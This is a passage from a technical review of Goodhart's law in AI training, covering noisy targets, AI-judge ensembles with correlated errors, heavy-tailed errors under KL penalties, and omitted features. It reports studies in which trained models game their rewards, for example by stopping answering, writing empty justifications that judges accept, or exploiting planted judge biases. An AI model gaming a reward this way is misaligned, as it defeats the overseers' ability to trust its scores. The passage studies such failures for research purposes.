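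The true reward in the same study is also a poor guide. It gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no usable answer. Before training, the model got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. After training, it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average of about 0.035. The average reward fell by only about 0.065, while the share of correct answers fell by 43 percentage points. Counting the questions without a usable answer would have revealed the problem immediately.

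Sahoo and Shenk's other measure, the Regret Gap, is the gain in the target minus a multiple of the gain in true reward. They estimate the multiple from the first tenth of training, assuming that the target and true reward move together then. But in their own run, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, within that first tenth, while the target rose. If the target and true reward move in opposite directions during calibration, the multiple is negative, and a later fall in true reward makes the gap look smaller. I would not rely on either measure without looking at the curves for the target and true reward.

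### What diagnosis cannot settle

Classifying a failure often takes judgement, even when the bad behaviour is obvious. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies a coding agent's trivial tests as extremal failure when the target is test coverage, and tests written without the underlying development work as causal failure when the target is the presence of unit tests. The two behaviours are nearly the same. To tell the failures apart, somebody would have to check whether writing tests to raise the score improved the code up to a point, which would indicate extremal failure, or never improved it, which would indicate causal failure.

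Sahoo and Shenk have a similar difficulty. Their model's answers grew until they filled the 256-token limit, and the model was instructed to give its verdict last. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the limit may have cut the verdict off. A test with a higher limit could distinguish these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk haven't run one.

A stand-in for the goal also measures only the cases to which someone applies it. In one pairing that Wang, Du and colleagues studied, the share of simple factual questions the model answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%, mostly because it stopped answering them. They measured the gold score on a different set of prompts, and it showed no collapse on that scale.

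Tests at low optimisation pressure are the least reliable. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words, and checked whether the model came to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. A trial of 100 steps would have caught two of the six. Exploitation started later when, in the first 60 steps, the favoured feature tended to appear in answers that failed the real task. This pattern might serve as an early indicator, though it rests on six cases.

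A target that is accurate on average can still fail. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses a target that ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. Performance can look acceptable while the optimiser stays close to its starting behaviour, but it collapses as the optimiser moves further away. A target that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate distances. Checks on typical answers therefore miss the answers that matter most under strong selection.

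A trial may not reveal causal failure at any level of optimisation pressure. Manheim points out that people usually choose the actions available in a test because they already understand what those actions do. His example is a campaign to protect crops by killing the birds that eat them, which fails because the birds also eat other pests. A trial that measured only the grain lost to birds would have made the campaign look successful.

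## Targets with small and independent error

If luck is distorting exam marks, a tutor can choose a more accurate exam, or set several papers and average the marks. Both remedies change the target without changing the optimiser. Averaging helps only to the extent that the papers' errors are independent, and experiments with AI judges suggest that the judges' errors often aren't.

### Predicting the goal from a high score

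Suppose that M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and normally distributed. Count both from their averages, so that an average applicant scores 0. The best prediction of G at a score of m is then m times the covariance of G and M, divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of G, the covariance is simply var(G), and the variance of M is var(G) + var(error). So

expected G at score m = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)).

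If the goal and the error both have a variance of 1, a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5. If the error variance is 0.25 instead, the same score predicts 2.4. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average.

A score of 3 is rarer on the more accurate exam, so it is fairer to compare the top scorers from equally large groups of applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, the top scorer on the noisier exam gets 4.58 on average and is worth 2.29. On the more accurate exam, the top scorer gets 3.62 and is worth 2.90. On a perfect exam, the top scorer would be worth 3.24.

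Whether an error is small depends on how much the applicants differ in ability. If they are all similar, so that var(G) is only 0.1, then with an error variance of 0.25, ability accounts for only 29% of the variance in scores, and on average most of an applicant's lead is luck.

### The optimiser's curse

Demski and Garrabrant identify regressional Goodhart with the optimiser's curse, citing Smith and Winkler (2006). Estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high on average for the chosen option, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. If five options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 1.16 on average.

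Shrinking the scores removes this predictable disappointment, but it may not improve the choice. If every option has the same error variance, the formula multiplies every score by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change. The tutor should expect the top scorer among his thousand applicants to be 23 marks above average instead of 46, but should still admit him.

Correcting for error can change which applicant is chosen when the error variances differ. Suppose var(G) is 1. One applicant scores 3 on a short test with an error variance of 2, and another scores 2 on a long exam with an error variance of 0.25. The formula predicts a G of 1.0 for the first applicant and 1.6 for the second. Without the correction, applicants measured with more error are overrepresented at the top of the list. If half of a large pool took the short test and half took the long exam, about eleven in twelve of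 those scoring above 3 would have taken the short test.

Even with equal variances, correcting for the error can change which option is chosen if the errors aren't normal. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the goal value G has a variance of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score near 10 almost certainly contains an error of +10, so subtracting 10 recovers G almost exactly. Picking the best of five by corrected score gives an average goal value of 1.16, compared with 0.67 when picking by raw score.

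Both corrections are Bayes estimates, which combine the score with prior knowledge of how the goal and the error vary. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the real situation is among the possibilities the designer considered. For example, if the tutor wrongly believes that the short test has an error variance of 0.25, he will predict 2.4 for the applicant who scored 3 on it and choose the wrong person.

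### Averaging several measures

If J measures each have error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the error variance of their average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this formula to groups of AI judges. With independent errors it reduces to σ²/J, so four exam papers cut an error variance of 1 to 0.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the applicant had a cold during all four papers, the variance falls only to 0.625. However many papers the tutor sets, it never falls below 0.5, the variance that two independent papers would give.

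The formula also gives an effective number of independent measures, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under what it calls mild assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the trained system's reward towards the ideal at a rate of n^(−1/2), so four times as many models halve the gap. This convergence fails if the models share an error that varies from answer to answer, because averaging more models doesn't reduce that error.

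Averaging can make a target worse if the measures differ in quality. If two measures have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is higher than that of the better measure alone. Giving the better measure four times the weight of the other reduces the variance to 0.8.

A target with small error can withstand much stronger selection, provided the error's distribution does not change. Afrin and Shihab show that when an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the score overstates the goal by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit holds if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. For K = 1,000, the limit is 3.7 if v is 1 and 1.9 if v is 0.25. With v at 0.25, the optimiser could search a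 trillion candidates before the limit reached 3.7.

### Keeping one measure for evaluation

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising one proxy and evaluating the result with another whose error is independent. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside test data. If the tutor admits students on exam marks alone, their interview scores will on average match their understanding, because he hasn't selected for luck in the interview.

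Keeping the interview as a check makes his selection less accurate. If the exam and the interview both have error variance 1, choosing one of 1,000 students by the average of the two scores, rather than by the exam alone, would raise the chosen student's value from 2.29 to 2.65. But both scores would then overstate that value by about 1.3. With a third measure, he could select on two and keep the third as a check. He also loses the check if he tries twenty selection rules and keeps the one whose students interview best, because he is then selecting on interviews.

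The measures in the target can't replace this outside check. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better, so no statistic computed from the scores can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any error that all the judges share, so disagreement between judges can reveal only the errors that differ.

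The outside measure has its own errors, which make the judges look more alike than they are because every judge appears to be wrong in the same place. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, but this needs a lot of data. They tried to certify a real group of judges from 80 pairs of answers, got a bound too loose to be useful, and estimated that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

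### Ensembles of reward models

Using an ensemble of reward models is like setting several exam papers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the data to imitate disagreement between human raters.

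They compared the plain mean of the five scores with two more cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Under best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score under the plain mean still rose and then fell. The cautious rules prevented this in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty, which limits the optimiser.

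All five proxies had learned from the same labels, including the mistakes, so averaging could remove only the errors that differed between training runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. They then measured how often a larger reward model scored a summary chosen by best-of-n above one from the unoptimised model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate runs.

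More independence therefore helped, but the members still shared errors that training could exploit. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while those trained under another, which rewarded factual accuracy, became short and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements. As an evaluator, a separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had learned from the same data as the ensemble.

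Using evaluators from different model families may not be enough either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on the GSM8K mathematics problems and rewarded it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed when training continued. Averaging four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed as the model learned to write empty justifications that most of the evaluators accepted.

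Showing the evaluator the true answer did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluations included the true answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did. This result comes from one easily checked task, so the 1% figure may not hold for other tasks, but it suggests that a little information from outside the panel can help more than three extra judges.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

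Several groups have since measured the correlation between AI judges' errors directly. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority of 100 human annotators on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation in a panel that checks labels for online shops.

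| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Agreement among the judges is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges, each right about 68% of the time, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

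The effective number does not measure the judges' accuracy. On one set of 400 comparisons, the three frontier models were 93.3% accurate by majority vote, although they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. The mixed panel, worth 3.8, was 91.5% accurate. On a harder set, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A designer who selects judges only for independence may choose weak ones.

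Kohli's panel didn't meaningfully beat its best member on any of three datasets, and on one it did 6.5 percentage points worse. The *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its judges. How unequal the judges were could explain the difference, since a plain vote dilutes the influence of a judge who is much better than the rest. Kohli's comparison is also slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers.

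Part of the frontier models' high correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels and found that the correlation among the ten open-weight judges barely changed. However, accurate judges are far more sensitive to wrong labels, which account for a larger share of their apparent errors. I would treat 0.56 as an upper estimate of the frontier models' correlation until somebody rechecks the labels.

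### Whether regressional failure can be avoided

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional failure "cannot be avoided", because an inexact metric necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail. In their model, with normal noise, this is right in the sense that the tutor will sometimes miss the best applicant. But of two random applicants, the one with the higher mark has the better understanding 75% of the time if the error variance equals var(G), and 85% of the time if it is a quarter of var(G).

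In this model the expected goal keeps rising with the score, so the claim doesn't imply that optimisation does harm. Shrinkage also removes the overestimate when the variances are known. Outside this model, "necessarily" is too strong. If the only error comes from rounding to the nearest mark, the error never exceeds half a mark, and an applicant who is more than one mark ahead of the rest always comes top. The size of a target's error, compared with the real differences between the options, is therefore a much better reason to reject it than the fact that it is inexact.

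### Why low noise does not protect against the other failures

The shrinkage formula relies on an error variance estimated from existing cases. Extremal, causal and adversarial failure can all occur without affecting that estimate.

In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the only error is that the worst action has the highest score. A designer who checks 100 actions at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. If he misses it, he measures an error variance of zero, the formula gives a fraction of 1, and he makes no correction. An exact maximiser then picks the worst action. Averaging ten targets won't help if all ten give that action a score of 100. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with their ensembles when training moved the answers into a region where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

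Small, independent error does not prevent causal failure. Suppose that the exam has an error variance of 0.25 and that the tutor coaches every applicant, which adds 2 to each score without improving anyone's understanding. Now M = G + 2 + error. The error variance is still 0.25, the correlation between marks and understanding is still 0.89, and the ranking is as good as before. If the tutor meant to improve their understanding, he has failed, and no measure of noise will reveal the failure.

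The tutor can't infer from the error variance among honest applicants how easily a dishonest one could inflate their score. Noise may even discourage gaming, because a tutor who shrinks scores correctly for honest applicants gives less weight to a noisier exam. If a leaked paper adds 3 to an applicant's score, the tutor's estimate of that applicant will rise by 1.5 on the noisier exam and by 2.4 on the more accurate one.

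## Targets whose error has a light tail

Two targets with the same error variance can behave very differently under strong selection. The variance mostly reflects errors of ordinary size, but an optimiser that searches widely will find the rare, very large ones. The tail of the error distribution, the part far from the average, determines how rare those are.

### Light and heavy tails

Human height has a light tail, so the tallest of a thousand random adults will be only slightly taller than the runner-up. Wealth has a heavy tail, and the richest of the thousand may own more than all the others together. If two people have an exceptionally large combined height, both are probably tall, whereas if their combined wealth is exceptionally large, one of them is probably very rich and the other ordinary.

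The normal distribution has a light tail. A draw lands more than five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million draws, and more than ten above about once in 10^23. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its draws exceed five standard deviations above average about once in 620 and ten about once in 4,800. Each further doubling of the distance from the average divides the chance by only about eight.

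*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a tail as heavy if, for every t above zero, e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x grows. This means that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. Only the upper tail matters when selecting for high scores, because that is where the target overstates the goal.

### Two targets compared

Suppose the goal G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Target A adds an error equal to 0.2 times a Student t variable with 3 degrees of freedom. This error has variance 0.12, so A's correlation with G is about 0.94. Target B adds a normal error with variance 1, so its correlation with G is only about 0.71. A looks like a much better target on ordinary data.

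| Score | Expected goal under A | Expected goal under B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 5.0 |

Under A, the expected goal value peaks at about 2.7 when the score is near 3.4, and drops below B's when the score reaches about 4.3. For an option that scores 10 on A, the shrinkage formula for normal errors would give an expected goal value of 8.9.

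A score above 10 reflects much stronger selection on B than on A, since about one option in 100,000 scores that high on A and fewer than one in a trillion do on B. Comparing equal fractions of the options is fairer. The top 1% have an average true value of about 2.4 under A and 1.9 under B. For the top one in 1,000 the average is about 2.4 under both, and for the top one in 10,000 it is about 0.8 under A and 2.8 under B.

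The reason is that the chance of a large error falls much faster with its size under B than under A. To score 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of 10 and an option worth 1 needs an error of 9. Under B, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a high score is strong evidence of a better option. Under A, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. For a score of 100, the errors needed are 99 and 100, and under A the first is only 1.04 times as likely as the second, so the score is almost no evidence of which option is better.

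### Results for independent errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, turn this reasoning into general conditions. They assume that the error is independent of the goal, and they model optimisation as keeping only the options whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the goal's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average goal value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of the selected options rises without limit.

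A heavy-tailed error can therefore be tolerable when the goal's tail is heavier, because most extreme scores then come from extremely good options. Designers rarely know the goal's tail, so Thomas and Kwa advise making the error light-tailed to be safe.

In the outcome called "catastrophic Goodhart", extreme selection does no better than a random choice. When the error is independent of the true value, selection never does worse than that. The outcome is still serious if a random option is dangerous, or if the designer relied on selection to make the system safe.

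*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, examines how the correlation between target and goal among the top fraction α of options changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average goal levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, as Student's t does in its tail, the correlation turns negative and the average goal falls back to where it began. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1.

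For a power-law error, they suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule was derived for goals that can't exceed 1, and it is much too strict for other goals. For target A, the limit would be the top 35%, although the average goal value keeps rising until about the top 0.3%.

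### A KL penalty needs a light tail

The standard KL penalty in chatbot training constrains the optimiser, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it may constrain it very little when the target has a heavy tail. If the score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof covers text generation, where the score depends only on the finished text, and does not require error and goal to be independent.

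They prove it by constructing the policy. Choose a very high score t, raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, and otherwise leave the starting behaviour alone. Since those answers all score more than t, the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log((c/t) / p),

where p is the original probability of a score above t. As t grows, c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows because p is also shrinking, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero.

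For target A with c = 10 and t = 1,000, 1% of the new policy's answers score above 1,000, which raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.2. With t = 1,000,000, the average score still rises by 15, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The goal hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are as before and the rest are no better than average on the goal. Under target B, raising the average score by 15 requires a divergence of at least 56, and the policy that does so with the least divergence also raises the goal by 7.5.

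Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches an arbitrarily high average goal value as the penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

The heavy-tailed result shows that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. With no limit on the KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues think the score and divergence are more likely to both grow, and the goal may grow with them. They expect failure when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a fixed value. Once the average score is large, a policy with limited divergence gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, they add that they can guarantee nothing about the goal if it is heavy-tailed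 too. One commenter on the post expects the error and the goal to have extremely heavy tails of about equal weight, in which case the theorem would establish little.

A developer therefore can't judge a KL penalty without knowing something about the target's tail. Other constraints depend less on the tail. The policy with 1% of its answers scoring above 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 11 million, so the penalty that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose would rule it out, as would a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

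### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

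Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its starting version, about the same as from picking the best of 1.7 million answers. This would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far too little to outweigh the penalty for that much divergence.

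This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiments measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, though heavy tails in the error and the true value could in principle cancel. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and results on two small models from 2024 or earlier are weak evidence about the scores that developers now use to train agents. Any score over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so its tail can look heavy only over a limited range, and the range that matters is the one training can reach.

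Light tails also didn't prevent the falls that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed when they optimised language models against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this was most likely because the error depended on the goal, though they say those reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Regressional or extremal failure

Thomas and Kwa classify failure caused by an independent, heavy-tailed error as regressional. The error has the same distribution at every value of the goal, so the relation between target and goal does not change at the extremes.

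Target A also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case of too simple a formula, even though its failure has a regressional cause. Someone who fitted a straight line to scores below 2 would expect the goal to rise by about 0.9 per point, and would be badly wrong at a score of 5.

The cause is the better guide to a remedy when a second measurement would have a new error. A reward model's error on a given answer is fixed, so an answer with an enormous error is a strange answer that the model scores wrongly, and the two labels describe the same event.

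### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these results. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to rate. Error also doesn't behave like independent noise in a later review's example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of inanimate copies of faces.

Some dependence is harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, considers a goal and an error that are jointly normal with covariance c. As the selection threshold rises, the expected goal rises in proportion to it, at a rate of

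(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2c).

They need to assume only that var(G) + c is positive, which means that the target and goal are positively correlated to begin with. Their assumption that the goal varies more than the error is stronger than necessary.

A counterexample from the discussion of the 2023 result, repeated in Kwa and colleagues' paper, shows how easily this can fail. The goal is normal with variance 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other options have no error. At every value of the goal, the error is light-tailed and averages zero. Options worth 6 are so rare that a score of 6 nearly always comes from an option worth between −1 and 1 with a large positive error, and the expected goal at that score is about 0.4.

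Kwa and colleagues say that the expected goal tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because an option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same score, and with a normal error this makes it far more likely to reach an extreme score. Their conclusion still holds. If every option had the same independent error with variance 4, the expected goal would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit, so measuring the best options perfectly has made the target worse under strong selection.

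Dependence between error and value can also make selection worse than chance. Thomas and Kwa ask readers to construct an unbiased evaluator for which this happens. In one solution, options with positive value have no error, while an option with a negative value g scores either g² or 2g − g², with equal probability. An option worth −10 scores 100 half the time and −120 the other half, so its average score is correct. If options become exponentially rarer as their value moves away from zero in either direction, options worth −10 are far more common than options worth 100. A score of 100 then almost always comes from an option worth −10, and a higher score from an even worse option.

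El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for an error that has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal. The error's tail is slightly heavier for worse options, which is enough to send the expected value of the goal to minus infinity as selection grows stronger. A designer would not detect this problem by checking the error's mean and variance at every value of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied one heavy-tailed case, in which the largest errors tend to occur with the smallest goal values. Selection drives the goal to its minimum, and they report that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This surprising result comes from comparing equal scores rather than equal selected fractions. If the goal averages 1 overall, it averages about α in the top fraction α whatever the tail, so the top 1% average about 0.01. The paper's subtitle describes the account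 as "independence-free", but the results cover only two particular forms of dependence.

Unlike El-Mhamdi and Hoang, they also reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. Target A is strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but only weak under the newer one.

Feedback may be one source of dependent, heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. The target matched the goal except that it underestimated this drift, and the two had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the highest goal value was 56,539, but the version with the highest target value had a goal value of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a suggestive toy example, and the numbers depend heavily on the parameters they chose.

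### Obtaining a light tail, and what it costs

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation itself. Sampling does give little warning of large errors, since a designer who audits 1,000 random options under target A has only about a 13% chance of seeing any error above 4. Maier and colleagues also call the strong Goodhart's law a plausible default, because the error can grow along every dimension that the target leaves out. That argument shows that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. It also overlooks the changes a designer can make to the target.

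The simplest change is to clip the target at a fixed maximum score. If a designer clips target A at 3, an exact maximiser that breaks ties at random gets an average goal value of about 2.5. Target B does better only when the optimiser selects more strictly than the top one in 2,000. With the cap at 2, the average falls to 2.1, and with the cap at 5 it is only 0.8, because most options that reach a score of 5 do so by luck. Choosing the cap well therefore requires some of the knowledge of the tail that the designer lacks.

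Clipping also discards real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose reward is profit. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward removes the system's incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Clipping does less harm when the exact size of the reward doesn't matter, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 during training.

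A ceiling on each answer's score removes the reward for extreme exploits, but a ceiling on the policy's average score, combined with a penalty on KL divergence, can encourage them. Once the average is near its ceiling, the optimiser can improve the objective most by reducing the divergence, and rare exploits with enormous scores keep the average high with the least divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all nearly optimal policies then achieve about as much of the goal as the starting policy.

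A target that is bounded from the start, such as a rating from 1 to 10, can still have an unbounded error. If a rater gives 10 to a plan worth −1,000, the error is 1,010. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that when the target has no long tail, the upper tail of the error essentially mirrors the lower tail of the goal. A bounded rating therefore limits how much a plan's value can be overstated only if the possible harm is also limited.

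Taking the median of several measures can lighten the tail without a ceiling. One measurement with target A's error overstates the goal by more than 5 in about one in 14,000 cases. The mean of three independent measurements does so in about one in 130,000 cases, because a single enormous error can raise the mean that far. The median does so in about one in 70 million, because at least two of the three measurements have to be more than 5 too high at once.

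The median is somewhat less accurate than the mean when errors are well behaved. With normal errors, the median of three measurements has about 35% more variance. The median also loses its advantage if the measurements share their large errors, as scores from AI judges often do. And if only one judge in three notices that a plan would be disastrous and scores it low, the median will still be one of the other two judges' scores.

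## Targets that cover what matters beyond the tested range

A light tail makes rare, random overestimates less likely, but it does not help when the target overstates every option beyond a certain point for the same reason. Protection against this systematic failure depends on which features the target covers and how it scores untested states.

### An oversimplified model and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant call the two forms of extremal failure model insufficiency, where the designer's formula is too simple, and change of regime, where the relation itself differs between regions. To illustrate the first, suppose every option so far has scored between 0 and 5, and the goal has always been close to the score. If the true relation is

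G = M − 0.02M²,

the score overstates the goal by at most 0.5 in that range, which a designer could easily put down to noise. The goal peaks at 12.5 when M is 25, returns to 0 when M is 50, and is −100 when M is 100.

Their examples of a change of regime involve wind. The relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A wind gauge may also read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance, so the damage at a given reading is greater than the designer expects.

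Enough accurate measurements between 0 and 5 would reveal the 0.02M² term, but no number of them would reveal a change of regime at a higher score. To detect that change, the designer has to test beyond it or understand what causes it.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example of a cloud of correlated points cut off by a circle, which also behaves like a change of regime. In many practical problems, such a boundary is a limit on resources.

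### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of features. People want more of every feature, but increasing any of them uses more of a limited stock of resources, and each has a minimum level. The target rises with some of the features and omits the rest. The paper proves that if the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the target, every omitted feature is at its minimum.

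To prove this, suppose the optimiser has settled on a state where beauty, which the target omits, is above its minimum. Reducing beauty slightly leaves the target unchanged and frees some resources. Spending those resources on happiness, which the target includes, raises the target. The original state therefore did not maximise the target.

This argument works for any search method and any weights on the included features, but it assumes that the features compete for resources. If beauty came with happiness and used no extra resources, reducing beauty would free up no resources, and the proof would fail.

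Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no feature can go below 0. The goal, which is the total of the four, starts at 16. The optimiser can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement equally, then reduce diversity and well-being equally to raise revenue and engagement further. The goal climbs to 20, the highest total the resources allow, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0.

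### When minimising an omitted feature does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that minimising the omitted features may not be bad. To show when it is, they introduce a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the states that reach that level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimum values are ignored. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either exceed the resources or push the goal below that level.

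They prove that compactness holds exactly when maximising any such target eventually drives the goal arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help produce compactness. If each extra unit of resource spent on a feature adds less to the goal than the last, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually do harm.

Neth objects that compactness doesn't show whether optimisation will do harm in the actual world. Compactness holds in his example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), where the goal is x + y, the target is x, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Optimising from (3, 3) lowers the goal from 6 to about 4.25, but optimising from (2, 2) leads to the same state and raises the goal from 4 to about 4.25. Whether optimisation does harm here depends on the starting point, which isn't part of the compactness condition. It also depends on how low beauty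 can fall. If the minimum were −10 instead of 0, the goal would end at about −5.7 from either start.

He also objects that compactness rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Passing x + y through a sigmoid creates such a limit, so compactness fails, but maximising happiness still leads to the same poor outcome.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
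- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

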